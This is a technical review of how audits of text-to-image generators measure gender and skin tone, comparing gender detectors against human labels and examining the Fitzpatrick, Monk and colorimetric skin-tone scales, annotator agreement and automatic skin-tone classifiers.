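| Detector | Clear images kept | Unclear images removed | Men labelled correctly | Women labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.0% | 0.0% | 97.5% | 90.2% |
| CLIP-Prob | 19.1% | 98.1% | 99.7% | 94.3% |
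| CLIP-Uncertain | 66.2% | 45.1% | 96.5% | 37.4% |
| BLIP-2 | 63.7% | 38.3% | 98.8% | 88.3% |
| Face++ | 97.9% | 71.2% | 98.1% | 77.1% |
| MiVOLO | 98.9% | 15.0% | 98.8% | 81.4% |
| FairFace | 98.4% | 71.6% | 98.7% | 88.3% |

Plain CLIP cannot label an image as unclear, so it assigned a gender to every image, including crowds and empty rooms. It understated the bias of all three generators, by 4.0% for Stable Diffusion 3, 4.9% for Dreamlike and 8.8% for SDXL. The share of unclear images rises in the same order. This would make sense if CLIP split the unclear images more evenly between women and men than the clear ones, but three generators are too few to establish the pattern.

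CLIP-Prob has the opposite problem, because it discards too many clear images. It drops images in which a face detector finds no face, then those for which CLIP's confidence in the chosen gender is below 90%. These rules removed nearly all the unclear images, but also 80.9% of the clear ones. About 1,000 of the 6,000 images remained, or between three and four for each combination of prompt and generator.

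Much of the overstated bias may come simply from having so few images left. Three images cannot be split evenly, so the lowest possible skew is one third, and a prompt that is equally likely to produce women and men has an average skew of 0.5. A prompt that produces only men has a skew of 1 however many images remain. Discarding images should therefore inflate the score most for the least skewed generator, Dreamlike. CLIP-Prob overstated Dreamlike's score by 27%, compared with about 9% for SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3. The remaining images may also have been unusually stereotyped, because stereotyped images are easy to label with confidence, but the published figures do not separate the two effects.

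CLIP-Prob's designers had reported 98% agreement with human annotators. Lyu and colleagues found an accuracy of 98.2% on the images CLIP-Prob kept, so the earlier figure may well be right, but it doesn't account for the images left out. The 90% rule is also poor at identifying wrong labels. Without any filter, CLIP labelled 95.5% of the clear images correctly, so most of the labels that the rule rejected must have been correct.

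Face detection worked much better as a filter. FairFace and Face++ return a label only when they detect a face, and each removed more than 70% of the unclear images while keeping about 98% of the clear ones. Many of the remaining unclear images presumably contain several faces. Gupta and Brown didn't use this filter, which probably mattered little for prompts that asked for headshots or similar images but would matter for prompts like those of Lyu and colleagues.

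### Which gender they assigned

All seven detectors labelled men more accurately than women. In the clear images, 27.6% of the people were women. By the formula in the previous section, FairFace's error rates would lower the measured share to 25.3%, and Face++'s would lower it to 22.6%.

CLIP labelled 90.2% of women correctly in this test, compared with at least 99% in Teo and colleagues' test on Stable Diffusion images from prompts that specified a face. Both sets of images came from Stable Diffusion or similar generators, but Lyu and colleagues' prompts described jobs, activities and places, and the resulting images could show much more than a face. The earlier accuracies would therefore be a poor basis for correcting the gender shares in this set.

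CLIP-Uncertain did far worse, labelling only 37.4% of women correctly, although it uses the same underlying model as plain CLIP. It first removes images that match "a photo of an object" better than "a photo of a person". It then compares each remaining image with three descriptions: a person who looks like a man, a person who looks like a woman, and a person with an uncertain gender. It also discards images that best match the third description. Plain CLIP compares each image with "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female". The two detectors kept different images, so their accuracies are not strictly comparable, but the wording probably accounts for much of such a large drop. An auditor who changes the descriptions therefore needs to test the classifier again.

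### Errors that cancel across prompts

CLIP-Uncertain mislabelled most of the women it counted, yet it overstated Dreamlike's bias score by only 13.8%. This is possible because the formula uses an absolute value, so a surplus of women gives the same score as an equal surplus of men.

Suppose a generator draws 12 men and 8 women for "engineer", and 4 men and 16 women for "nurse". The skews are 0.2 and 0.6, with an average of 0.4. A detector that mislabels two women as men in each set counts 14 men and 6 women among the engineers, and 6 men and 14 women among the nurses. Both skews are now 0.4, so the average is still correct even though the skew for each occupation is off by 0.2.

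Lyu and colleagues therefore also compared the detectors with people on each prompt. They dropped the absolute value, so a prompt's score runs from −1 when it produces only women to +1 when it produces only men, and averaged the size of each detector's errors over the 100 prompts. If a prompt has 20 clear images, one mislabelled person changes its score by 0.1.

| Detector | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3 | Dreamlike |
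|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| CLIP-Prob | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| CLIP-Uncertain | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Face++ | 0.11 | no result | 0.18 |
| MiVOLO | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| FairFace | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

MiVOLO, which came closest to the human scores overall, was off by 0.21 for the average Dreamlike prompt, the equivalent of two mislabelled people in 20. FairFace was further off on Dreamlike's overall score but about twice as accurate prompt by prompt. Most audits report results for individual occupations, so FairFace suits them better, but an auditor who chose a detector by its overall score would pick MiVOLO.

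An error of 0.1 or 0.2 rarely changes an audit's conclusion when the result is very lopsided, such as when every surgeon is a man. It can easily change the conclusion when a prompt produces a nearly even split, or when an auditor compares the same occupation in two generators. By the human labels, 31.7% of the 300 combinations of prompt and generator produced men in every clear image, and only 6% were balanced.

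### A combined detector and its test

Lyu and colleagues used these results to build CLIP-Enhance, a detector that discards images in which a face detector finds no clear face. A second program, YOLOv8, then draws a box around each person, and CLIP-Enhance discards the image if the second-largest box is more than half the size of the largest. Otherwise it crops the image to the person and passes the crop to CLIP.

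The new detector kept 97.5% of the clear images, removed 82.9% of the unclear ones, and labelled 92.4% of women and nearly 99% of men correctly. Its bias scores differed from the human scores by 0.53% for SDXL, 1.23% for Stable Diffusion 3 and 0.47% for Dreamlike. Its average error per prompt was also the lowest for all three generators, at 0.048 to 0.073.

However, the researchers tested CLIP-Enhance on the images whose errors had guided its design, and they set aside no fresh images to check it. Their fixes may suit the particular mistakes in this set. The risk is smaller than it would be for a network trained on the 6,000 labels, because CLIP-Enhance combines existing models with a few simple rules. Finding a face and cropping out the background are sensible steps for almost any portrait, so the detector will probably remain better than plain CLIP on new images. It is much less certain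 to remain better than FairFace, which was already closer to the human score for Stable Diffusion 3.

The small errors are also weak evidence of how precisely CLIP-Enhance would measure a generator in a new audit. With 20 images per prompt, even the human-labelled score would probably change by about 0.01 in a second batch from the same generator, more than any of the three errors. Other kinds of image could cause larger problems. All the prompts asked for one real person, so the test covers neither illustrations nor prompts that call for a group. The rule about a second person would also remove many pictures of a nurse with a patient.

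A new audit can check its classifier on a sample of the images it audits. *EquiSteer*, which tests a method for making generators fairer, sampled 50 images for every combination of attribute, generator and method, including the unmodified generators. This design can show whether the classifier becomes less accurate on images changed by the method, although 50 images will reveal only a large drop in accuracy.

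### What gender classifiers respond to

Researchers studied why gender classifiers make more mistakes on some groups well before anyone used the classifiers to audit image generators. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested commercial systems from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii on portraits of parliamentarians from three African and three Nordic countries. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. According to *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021), the test set contained 1,270 images, and all three systems did worst on darker-skinned women, though one was most accurate on darker-skinned men.

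The companies soon released new versions. Between May 2017 and August 2018, the gap in error rates between the best and worst groups fell from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Megvii and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. Amazon's system, which was not in the original test, still misclassified 31.4% of the darker-skinned women in 2018. The *Gender Shades* figures therefore describe versions that have since been replaced, and an auditor cannot use them as error rates for a current classifier.

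Microsoft later stopped offering gender and age prediction as a general service, closing it to new customers in June 2022 and to existing ones a year later. Its *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* cites the risk of stereotyping, discrimination and unfair denial of services. Lyu and colleagues note that Naik and Nushi used Microsoft's classifier in an audit of image generators published in 2023. Outside researchers can no longer repeat those measurements with the same classifier.

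*Gender Shades* showed that the systems made more mistakes on darker-skinned women in these photographs, but comparing existing photographs cannot isolate the cause, because skin colour may vary with hairstyle, age or lighting. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) describes experiments that changed only the skin colour in photographs of real people. This had little effect on the predicted gender, while information about hair seemed to matter.

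Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, extended the experiment to other features by generating the faces. They found directions in StyleGAN2's internal numerical space that corresponded to skin colour, hair length and gender. By moving along these directions, they produced sets of eight related faces, one for each combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and more masculine or more feminine appearance. From 1,000 sets they removed faces that looked fake or ambiguous, and then children and teenagers, which left 5,335 images.

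The generator did not always produce the intended face, so five paid annotators rated each attribute of every image, and their ratings served as the reference. The researchers tested two gender classifiers of their own, one trained on CelebA and the other on the more diverse FairFace photographs. On the parliamentarians, both made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women, as the commercial systems had. On the generated faces, changing the skin colour had no consistent effect. The classifiers made more errors on women with short hair than on women with longer hair. In a regression that accounted for all the rated attributes, facial hair, gender, make-up, hair length and age had significant effects, while the effect of skin colour was negligible.

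Hair length explains how the two tests could disagree. Almost none of the lighter-skinned women among the parliamentarians had short hair, so a classifier that often misclassified short-haired women would make most of its mistakes on darker-skinned women. Their higher error rate was real whatever its cause, but the cause affects the remedy. Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races to the training data, whereas the original test's results would suggest adding darker-skinned women.

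The experiment has weaknesses, most of which the researchers point out. StyleGAN2 often added a beard when they lengthened a man's hair, which may have hidden the errors that long hair alone would cause. It also tended to add earrings to darker-skinned women, and the classifiers could have relied on these to predict gender. The regression assumed that each attribute acts independently, which the researchers knew to be untrue. They did not test any commercial system, so the finding about skin colour may not hold for the products in *Gender Shades*. The researchers all had positions at Amazon Web Services, and Amazon's own gender classifier had done badly on the parliamentarians.

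Hair length could matter as much as skin colour in audits of image generators, because a classifier may miss more women if a new version of a generator draws more of them with short hair. A generator that exaggerates femininity creates the opposite problem by making the classifier's task easy. *Beyond the Prompt* describes the people in its images as having strongly marked sex characteristics, which made hand labelling unambiguous in nearly all cases.

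The background can matter too. Dong and Wang cite research by Meister and colleagues in which background colours and other incidental features predicted gender even after the person had been removed from the photograph. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, 2025) found that incidental features also strongly influenced the gender bias measured in models. Large changes in lighting, which is not strongly correlated with gender, had little effect. Cropping, as in CLIP-Enhance, removes much of the background but leaves clothing, hair and anything the person is holding.

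### The objection to two labels

Lyu and colleagues tested only women and men because the detectors had no other labels. Many scholars object to such labels on principle. Os Keyes argued in 2018 that a trans-inclusive system for defining someone's gender without consent is "a contradiction in terms", and warned that automatic gender recognition could be used to police access to bathrooms. Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker showed in 2019 that face-analysis systems reduce gender to how a person looks. Dong and Wang, who review this literature, distinguish three complaints: assigning a gender overrides what people say about themselves, the classifier reinforces norms about how women and men should look, and the labels erase everyone who is neither.

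Dong and Wang point out that the first complaint is much weaker for generated figures, because they have only a perceived gender and a label cannot misgender anyone. Balakrishnan and colleagues compare generated faces to the Venus de Milo and Michelangelo's *David*, marble statues that onlookers readily call female and male.

This reply addresses the charge of misgendering but not the other two complaints. An auditor who counts long-haired figures as women still treats long hair as a sign of womanhood. Perceived gender also need not be binary, because viewers may see a figure as androgynous or be unable to decide. Two generators could have the same measured share of women even if one regularly produced androgynous people and the other never did.

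A third label helps only if it has a clear meaning. Dong and Wang criticise a study of films whose "androgynous" label covered both scenes with people of several genders and cases where the model was uncertain. Lyu and colleagues gave their annotators a separate category for non-binary and other unusual cases, but the published shares for men, women and unclear images already add up to about 100%, so the annotators must have used it rarely, if at all. The unclear group also included images on which the annotators could not agree on a gender. An androgynous face could therefore be grouped with images of empty rooms, and a filter that was better at detecting unclear images would remove it from the audit more reliably.

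Dong and Wang recommend averaging a classifier's scores instead of assigning each person to a category, because this can reduce bias in the total. The scores need to be calibrated, so that about 70% of the images scored at 70% for "woman" have that reference label. CLIP's confidence scores in Lyu and colleagues' test look too low for this. It classified about 95% of the clear images correctly but seldom reached 90% confidence, and averaging such scores would make a lopsided generator look more balanced than it is. An auditor could recalibrate the scores with hand-labelled images. However, annotators would need to record what they see in those images, including when they disagree, to measure how often a generator depicts people outside the two categories.

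## The Fitzpatrick and Monk scales as labels for skin in images

Skin colour varies continuously, so an auditor who wants to report how many generated people have dark skin must decide where dark skin begins. Most auditors use an existing scale to decide. For years they usually used the Fitzpatrick skin type, a medical classification of how skin reacts to the sun. Many researchers now prefer the Monk Skin Tone scale, ten shades that a sociologist designed to describe how people look. With either scale, people often give the same face different labels, and the labels depend partly on the pictured person's race.

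### From sunburn to six colours

Thomas Fitzpatrick, a dermatologist at Harvard Medical School, devised his classification in 1975 to predict how patients would react to ultraviolet treatment. *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (Schumann, Olanubi et al., 2023) explains that it used a patient's skin, hair, eyes and history of sunburn to estimate the risk of burning. The scale began with four types, and types V and VI were added later to include people of Asian, Indian and African descent. *Beyond Skin Tone* (Thong, Joniak and Xiang, 2023) quotes the definition of type I as skin that "always burns and never tans", while type VI never burns.

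Computer scientists adopted the six Fitzpatrick types as a scale from light to dark. Buolamwini and Gebru used them to compare gender classifiers on lighter and darker faces. Groh and colleagues built Fitzpatrick17k, a set of about 17,000 clinical images of skin conditions, and had crowd workers choose a type for each image. *Skin Deep* (Barrett, Chen and Zhang, 2023) reviewed 50 computer-vision papers from 2017 to 2022 that labelled skin tone. Most of those that used human annotators referred to the Fitzpatrick scale, though several reduced it to "lighter" and "darker".

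Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023), an audit of 5,100 pictures from Stable Diffusion, also used Fitzpatrick's six categories for skin. Reporters judged each person's gender by eye, partly because software often mislabels women of colour. More than 80% of the pictures for the prompt "inmate" fell into the three darkest skin categories. That share depends only on the boundary between types III and IV, and it does not distinguish a light brown face from a very dark one.

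Bloomberg compared this figure with the share of people of colour in the US prison population, which is less than half. But prison statistics record race, and many people of colour have skin lighter than type IV. According to a summary of the study, *Stable Diffusion may amplify biases in its training data*, Bloomberg warned that skin colour does not equal race or ethnicity, so such comparisons are not valid. The 80% figure better supports the claim that Stable Diffusion gave inmates darker skin than people in high-status jobs, because that comparison applies the same scale to both sets of images.

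### A medical type without a patient

A doctor determines a Fitzpatrick type by examining or questioning a patient. *The CHROMA FIT Dataset* (2024) notes that, strictly speaking, a trained practitioner has to assign it in person, and *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments* (2022) states that a label based only on an image is not on the Fitzpatrick scale. Arun Vemury of the US Department of Homeland Security objects to calling such labels Fitzpatrick types for the same reason, and because medical research has found that the types are an unreliable guide to pigmentation. The problem is worse for generated people, who have no reaction to sunlight to assess, so an annotator who labels a generated face type IV is only choosing the fourth of six colours.

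The scale's history also explains why it describes dark skin so coarsely. According to Barrett and colleagues, Fitzpatrick designed the first version explicitly for white people. The two types added later have to cover most of the variation in brown and black skin. Lighter and darker brown faces may therefore receive the same label, so an audit that uses the scale could miss a generator's tendency to draw Black people only with relatively light skin.

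Thong and colleagues cite a finding that up to half of dermatologists also use the Fitzpatrick types to describe race or ethnicity. Published percentages based on these types are hard to interpret because a type may refer to a sunburn history, a colour or a race.

### Three numbers for a colour

CIELAB, a standard colour space, describes a colour with three numbers. Lightness, L*, runs from 0 for black to 100 for white. The second number, a*, is positive for reddish colours and negative for greenish ones, and b* is positive for yellowish colours and negative for bluish ones. Human skin has positive values of both. The distance between two colours is

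ΔE = √[(difference in L*)² + (difference in a*)² + (difference in b*)²].

Researchers can compare skin tone labels with measured skin colour. In *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024) measured the skin of 1,747 volunteers with a colorimeter, a handheld device that lights a small patch of skin with its own lamps and records the colour. The volunteers also rated their own skin by choosing a description from the Fitzpatrick scale and a colour from each of two ten-shade palettes, the Monk scale and a new one by the researchers.

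The volunteers' skin lightness (L*) ranged from about 30 to 70. One Fitzpatrick step corresponded to 14.7 units of L* on average, and one Monk step to 7.4, so the whole range covered fewer than three Fitzpatrick steps. A statistical model that included measured colour and race explained 30% of the variation in the Fitzpatrick answers. The model for the Monk scale, which also included the test conditions, explained 57%. These results concern the medical descriptions of how skin reacts to the sun, not the six colours that annotators match to pictures, but they confirm that this reaction is a poor substitute for skin colour.

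### The individual typology angle

Many researchers reduce CIELAB to a single number, the individual typology angle (ITA):

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π.

On a chart with b* on the horizontal axis and L* on the vertical axis, this is the angle of a line from the point where L* is 50 and b* is 0 to the measured colour. Skin with an L* of 60 and a b* of 18 has an ITA of 29°. Dermatologists usually divide the angle into six categories:

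| Category | ITA |
|---|---|
| Very light | above 55° |
| Light | 41° to 55° |
| Intermediate | 28° to 41° |
| Tan | 10° to 28° |
| Brown | −30° to 10° |
| Dark | below −30° |

ITA also has six categories, so researchers may be tempted to treat them as Fitzpatrick types. Barrett and colleagues found that two of the better-documented projects in their review, including a later one by Groh and colleagues, had calculated ITA and divided it into six groups modelled on Fitzpatrick's. Ten of the other papers labelled skin automatically, most often with ITA, and all but one sorted the results into eight or fewer ranges.

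ITA cut-offs give consistent labels but can't recover the medical Fitzpatrick type. Someone with type III skin who spends a summer outdoors has a lower ITA in September than in May but is still type III. The cut-offs also turn a small difference in colour into a difference of category, which matters most when many faces lie near a boundary.

ITA leaves out a*, so it does not measure how red the skin is. Two faces with an L* of 60 and a b* of 18 have the same ITA even if their a* values are 8 and 14, a ΔE of 6. Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Skin Tone in the Wild*, blame this omission for systematic misclassification. Cook and colleagues add that there is no theoretical reason for choosing 50 as the reference lightness.

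Because of that reference value, a rise in yellowness (b*) lowers the ITA of skin with an L* above it and raises the ITA of skin with an L* below it. At an L* of 60, raising b* from 12 to 18 lowers the ITA from 40° to 29°, as if the skin had become darker. At an L* of 40, the same change raises the ITA from −40° to −29°, which moves the face from "dark" to "brown". An image generator that adds a yellow tint to all its pictures could therefore seem to darken light faces and lighten dark ones, even if L* stayed the same.

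### Ten shades for describing people

Ellis Monk, a Harvard sociologist who studies how skin tone affects people's lives, devised his scale in 2019. According to The Harvard Gazette's *Teaching algorithms about skin tones* (2022), he chose the colours after extensive fieldwork in the United States and Brazil. Google adopted the scale in May 2022 and released it for anyone to use. It comes as ten flat swatches and ten shaded spheres, called orbs, which show how each tone looks under uneven light.

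Six shades are too few to describe dark skin well, but a long list makes labelling harder. Schumann and colleagues mention the 36-shade von Luschan chart, on which annotators may struggle to tell neighbouring colours apart. Google's *A closer look at the research* describes reliable labelling with 40 shades as "almost impossible". The Monk scale makes no reference to sunburn, so annotators can apply it to a photograph or a generated face without guessing at a medical history.

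Heldreth, Monk and colleagues (2024), in *Which Skin Tone Measures are the Most Inclusive?*, asked 2,214 people in the United States how well three scales represented them: the Fitzpatrick scale, the ten-shade Monk scale and the 40-shade palette of the cosmetics brand Fenty Beauty. Respondents found the Fitzpatrick scale less inclusive than the other two, especially if they had darker skin, were women or belonged to a racial minority. Their ratings of the Monk and Fenty scales showed no statistically significant difference.

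This is good evidence that more people see themselves in the Monk scale than in the Fitzpatrick scale, but not that they would choose the right shade. In the study by Cook and colleagues, whether volunteers preferred the Monk scale or the new palette depended on the background. Every racial group preferred the new palette against grey. Against a white background, Asian, Hispanic and white volunteers preferred the Monk scale, although its light shades were the ones that matched measured skin worst.

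### How much annotators agree

Many researchers report too little about their annotators for readers to judge the labels. Of the 50 papers that Barrett and colleagues reviewed, only nine described the procedure, analysed uncertainty and reported the distribution of skin tones. Of the other 41, eight did not name the scale and seven did not make clear who had applied it. Four of the 50 papers used racial terms, such as "Asian-skin", as skin tones.

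Barrett and colleagues then tested whether the design of the task affects the labels. They recruited 165 people in the United States, 78% of them white, and showed each person six pictures, either portraits or close-ups of skin conditions. Participants marked a lower and an upper limit for the skin tone on a continuous slider, with either the Fitzpatrick or the Monk colours beneath it as a guide. They agreed more on portraits than on close-ups, but the choice of scale made no significant difference to agreement. Participants tended to give narrower ranges when the scale ran from dark to light.

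The experiment used only 23 pictures, and the slider let participants choose positions between the colours, so it could easily have missed a difference between the scales. But its results give no reason to expect that replacing Fitzpatrick's colours with Monk's will by itself make annotators more consistent. The better agreement on portraits doesn't necessarily mean the skin labels were better, either. Barrett and colleagues suggest that annotators may have inferred race from the face and let that influence their choice.

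Schumann and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, tested the Monk scale on a larger set of pictures. They collected 1,515 images of 19 people whose skin covered all ten shades, in different poses and lighting. Monk, a co-author, supplied the reference labels. Five professional annotators in each of India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana then labelled each image. The median label was within one shade of Monk's for 18 of the 19 people, and the average distance was 0.78 of a shade in both good and poor light.

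Annotators in different countries used the scale differently, even in a preliminary test with five photographers in India and five in the United States. For one person, Subject 14, the Indian photographers mostly chose shades 3 to 5 and the Americans shades 5 to 7. An audit that counted everyone from shade 6 upwards as dark-skinned could therefore classify the same person differently depending on where its annotators lived. When the lighting is poor or unknown, Schumann and colleagues recommend at least ten labels per image, two from each of five regions, instead of the usual three.

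They also report intraclass correlations, which measure how much of the variation in labels comes from differences between the pictured people rather than between annotators. A value of 1 means perfect consistency, and the values for the five countries ranged from 0.86 to 0.94. Annotators can still often choose different shades when the correlation is this high. When three annotators labelled 1,000 people for Matias and colleagues, the intraclass correlation was 0.94, but pairs of annotators chose the same Monk shade only 38.8% of the time and were within one shade 88% of the time. The correlation was high partly because the sample contained 100 people from each shade, so the differences between people were large.

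Many image generators produce images of mostly light-skinned people, and the same disagreements would lower the correlation in this narrower range of skin tones. The drop may be modest, since Schumann and colleagues also collected labels for 86,809 faces from Open Images, a large public collection of mostly light-skinned people, and the correlation was still between 0.875 and 0.91.

### Race in the judgment of colour

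Using many annotators reduces errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that they share. In a second experiment, Cook and colleagues measured the skin of eight people with the colorimeter and showed photographs of them to 1,523 raters. Four of the people identified as Black and four as white, but some of the Black and white subjects had nearly the same skin lightness.

Raters nevertheless gave the white subjects lighter labels. After the researchers accounted for measured colour, the gap was 2.1 shades on the Monk scale, equivalent to 17.6 units of L*. That is more than 40% of the range from 30 to 70 that they had found among volunteers. Asian, Black, Hispanic and white raters all showed this pattern, and the differences between these groups were about a third of a shade or less.

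The experiment had only eight subjects, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. It also can't show which features caused the effect. Hair, facial shape or a conscious guess about race could have influenced the raters. But the direction of the effect agrees with earlier experiments, including one in which perceived race changed how light a grey-scale face looked.

Schumann and colleagues could not have detected this error by comparing annotators with Monk, because he also judged photographs by eye, and any bias he shared with the annotators would have counted as agreement. Recruiting annotators in several regions, as Schumann and colleagues advise, is still sensible because it averages out regional differences, but Cook and colleagues found a strong race effect even with about 250 diverse raters per image.

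If an audit is meant to measure how dark people look to viewers, the influence of race on human labels is part of what it should capture. But if it is meant to measure the colours in the images, that influence could make two generators seem different when they use exactly the same skin colours. The generator whose faces had more features that viewers associate with Black people would seem to produce darker skin.

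Human judgment also has an advantage over pixel values. Cook and colleagues photographed each subject with three cameras, one of which made faces about 23 units of L* (lightness) lighter than another did. Raters' labels for those two cameras' photos differed by the equivalent of only five or six units, less than one shade on either palette, so the raters evidently allowed for much of the difference in exposure.

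### The Monk shades as colours

The Monk scale's steps from light to dark are very uneven, although they look regular. *Monastic Color Reproduction* (Cheng, 2024), a US Food and Drug Administration study, lists the CIELAB values that Google published. The table below gives the ITA values calculated from them.

| Monk shade | L* | a* | b* | ITA | ITA category | ΔE to next shade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
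| 1 | 94.2 | 1.5 | 5.4 | 83° | Very light | 2.7 |
| 2 | 92.3 | 2.1 | 7.3 | 80° | Very light | 7.2 |
| 3 | 93.1 | 0.2 | 14.2 | 72° | Very light | 6.6 |
| 4 | 87.6 | 0.5 | 17.7 | 65° | Very light | 11.5 |
| 5 | 77.9 | 3.5 | 23.1 | 50° | Light | 23.4 |
| 6 | 55.1 | 7.8 | 26.7 | 11° | Tan | 14.8 |
| 7 | 42.5 | 12.3 | 20.5 | −20° | Brown | 13.8 |
| 8 | 30.7 | 11.7 | 13.3 | −55° | Dark | 15.1 |
| 9 | 21.1 | 2.7 | 6.0 | −78° | Dark | 7.0 |
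| 10 | 14.6 | 1.5 | 3.5 | −84° | Dark | n/a |

Shades 1 and 2 are only 2.7 units apart, less than the average difference of 3.5 units that Cook and colleagues found between the two sides of a volunteer's face. Shade 3 is slightly lighter than shade 2, and an annotator has to distinguish them mainly by how yellow they are. The step from shade 5 to shade 6 is more than eight times as large as the step from shade 1 to shade 2, and no shade falls into ITA's intermediate category.

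A one-shade error can therefore be unnoticeable or very obvious. Off-by-one accuracy, the share of labels that are correct or one step away, counts both the same. Most of the results for trained classifiers in the next section are off-by-one accuracies.

Most of the shades also lie outside the range of measured skin. Cook and colleagues' volunteers had L* values between about 30 and 70, and only shades 6, 7 and 8 fall within that range. Cheng compared the scale with 3,840 measurements from another study and found that it did not match them well either, though that study included no group of African descent. Monk has not published how he arrived at the exact colours.

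This matters a good deal for software that assigns each face to the nearest swatch, and less for human annotators, who can treat the shades as relative positions from lightest to darkest. Using the colours measured by Cook and colleagues, such software would place most of the volunteers between shades 5 and 8, including many whom annotators would put in the lightest shades. An audit might still find some faces in shades 1 to 4, because faces in brightly lit pictures can have higher L* values than the skin itself, but those labels would depend heavily on the lighting. *DALL-Eval* is one of the audits that matched skin pixels directly to the scale.

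### Printed charts, screens and orbs

Printed shades of the Monk scale can differ from the official ones. Google lists red, green and blue values for each shade but does not state which colour standard they follow. Cheng sent the values to an office laser printer and measured the result. The printed shades 3 and 4 were both closest to the official shade 2, and the printed shade 10 was closest to the official shade 9. A cheaper inkjet printer produced an accurate chart on glossy paper after a search for the right input values, but it could not make shade 10 dark enough on matte paper.

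Printing mainly affects researchers who hold a chart against real skin. In an image audit, the palette and the picture usually appear on the same screen, so a badly adjusted display shifts the colours of both. But when Cook and colleagues put the Monk scale on a white background instead of a grey one, volunteers rated their own skin 0.7 of a shade lighter. Two audits of the same images could disagree by that much if they used different backgrounds.

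Google recommends the Monk scale's orbs rather than its flat swatches for labelling pictures, but the orbs overlap in colour. Cheng found 1,075 different colours in 8,000 pixels of the orb for shade 1, and some of them matched flat swatches as far along the scale as shade 6. The shading probably helps annotators to imagine a face in uneven light, but it also makes neighbouring orbs harder to tell apart.

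### A palette based on measured skin

Cook and colleagues designed their alternative, the Colorimetric Skin Tone scale, from 2,517 colorimeter measurements of faces. They spaced ten lightness values (L*) evenly between 70 and 20 and gave each the hue and colour intensity typical of skin at that lightness. On an evenly spaced scale, a one-step error is roughly the same size everywhere.

The new colorimetric scale did better than Monk's when people labelled the eight photographed subjects. The researchers compared each shade's colour with the average measured skin colour of the subjects given that label. The difference (ΔE) was below 15 for all ten shades of the new scale, but only for shades 6 to 9 of Monk's. Intraclass correlations were 0.90 to 0.92 for the new scale and 0.81 to 0.89 for Monk's. The race effect shrank from 17.6 to 13.3 units of L*, but was still about two shades.

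Some of this advantage came from the design of the test. The researchers derived their colours from colorimeter readings and then scored both scales against readings from the same kind of device, whereas Monk meant his shades to represent how people see skin. Generated faces also have no physical skin to measure, so this kind of accuracy does not apply to them. The new scale's even spacing and higher consistency are better reasons to use it in an audit of an image generator.

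Both palettes still order skin only from light to dark, but skin also varies in hue, from more red to more yellow. When Cook and colleagues had volunteers rate themselves, even the largest difference in hue they observed changed the label by little more than one shade on either palette. Thong and colleagues therefore propose measuring hue separately from lightness. They found that common image collections contain too much light, reddish skin and too little dark, yellowish skin, and that generative models trained on them reproduce this imbalance. An auditor counting Monk shades could detect the shortage of dark skin but would hardly detect the shortage of yellowish skin.

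Some auditors now avoid skin-tone categories. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) records lightness and hue as continuous values from all the visible skin in a picture. This removes the scales' uneven steps and the annotators' assumptions about race. However, it also means that nobody adjusts for exposure as human annotators do, so the light in a generated scene directly affects the result.

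## Automatic skin-tone classifiers tested on photographs in 2026

A classifier trained on human skin-tone labels might learn to allow for lighting, as annotators do, and then label any number of images cheaply. *Large-Scale Dataset and Benchmark for Skin Tone Classification in the Wild* (Matias, Costa and colleagues, 2026) presents SkinToneNet, a classifier trained on Skin Tone in the Wild, the dataset whose annotators were discussed in the previous section. SkinToneNet's label is usually within one Monk shade of the human label, but it matches exactly less than half the time, and the classifier does worse on photographs from other sources.

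### One label per person

Skin Tone in the Wild contains 42,313 photographs of 3,564 people, taken from seven existing sets of face photographs. One expert annotator chose a single Monk shade for each person, which applies to all photographs of that person. The annotator worked with reference photographs on the screen and a ten-page protocol that forbade inferences from race or lighting. To check the labels, two more annotators then labelled 1,000 of the people, 100 from each shade.

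This even spread explains how the intraclass correlation could be 0.94 when exact agreement was only 38.8% and agreement within one shade 88%. The calculation is roughly

intraclass correlation ≈ variance between people / (variance between people + variance of one annotator's errors).

If people are spread evenly over ten shades, the variance in shade is 8.25. If 49.2% of the paired labels differ by one shade and 12% differ by two, the average squared difference is 0.972. Half of that, 0.486, is the error variance of one annotator, so the correlation is 8.25 / 8.736, or 0.94. If the people were spread evenly over only three neighbouring shades, the same disagreements would give a correlation of 0.58. The published figure therefore mainly shows that annotators can order people from light to dark across the whole scale.

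### Exact and off-by-one accuracy

Random guessing among ten equally common shades will be exactly right 10% of the time and within one shade 28% of the time. The table gives exact accuracy first, then off-by-one accuracy.

| Classifier | Skin Tone in the Wild | Monk's example photographs | Casual Conversations v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| stone | 12% / 28% | 14% / 45% | n/a |
| SkinToneCCV | 34% / 72% | 14% / 40% | n/a |
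| SkinToneNet | 43% / 87% | 36% / 86% | 26% / 71% |

The missing entries have published values, but their off-by-one accuracies are lower than their exact accuracies, which is impossible because every exact match also counts as within one shade.

Rejón Piña and Ma's *Skin Tone Classifier (stone)* is a free tool that finds the face or skin, extracts the dominant colours and assigns a colour category. It did no better than guessing on Skin Tone in the Wild, possibly in part because the Monk colours are unevenly spaced. *INFELM* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an audit of image generators by researchers at TikTok, shows a set of faces for which a nearest-colour method mostly returned shade 6, whatever the person's skin tone.

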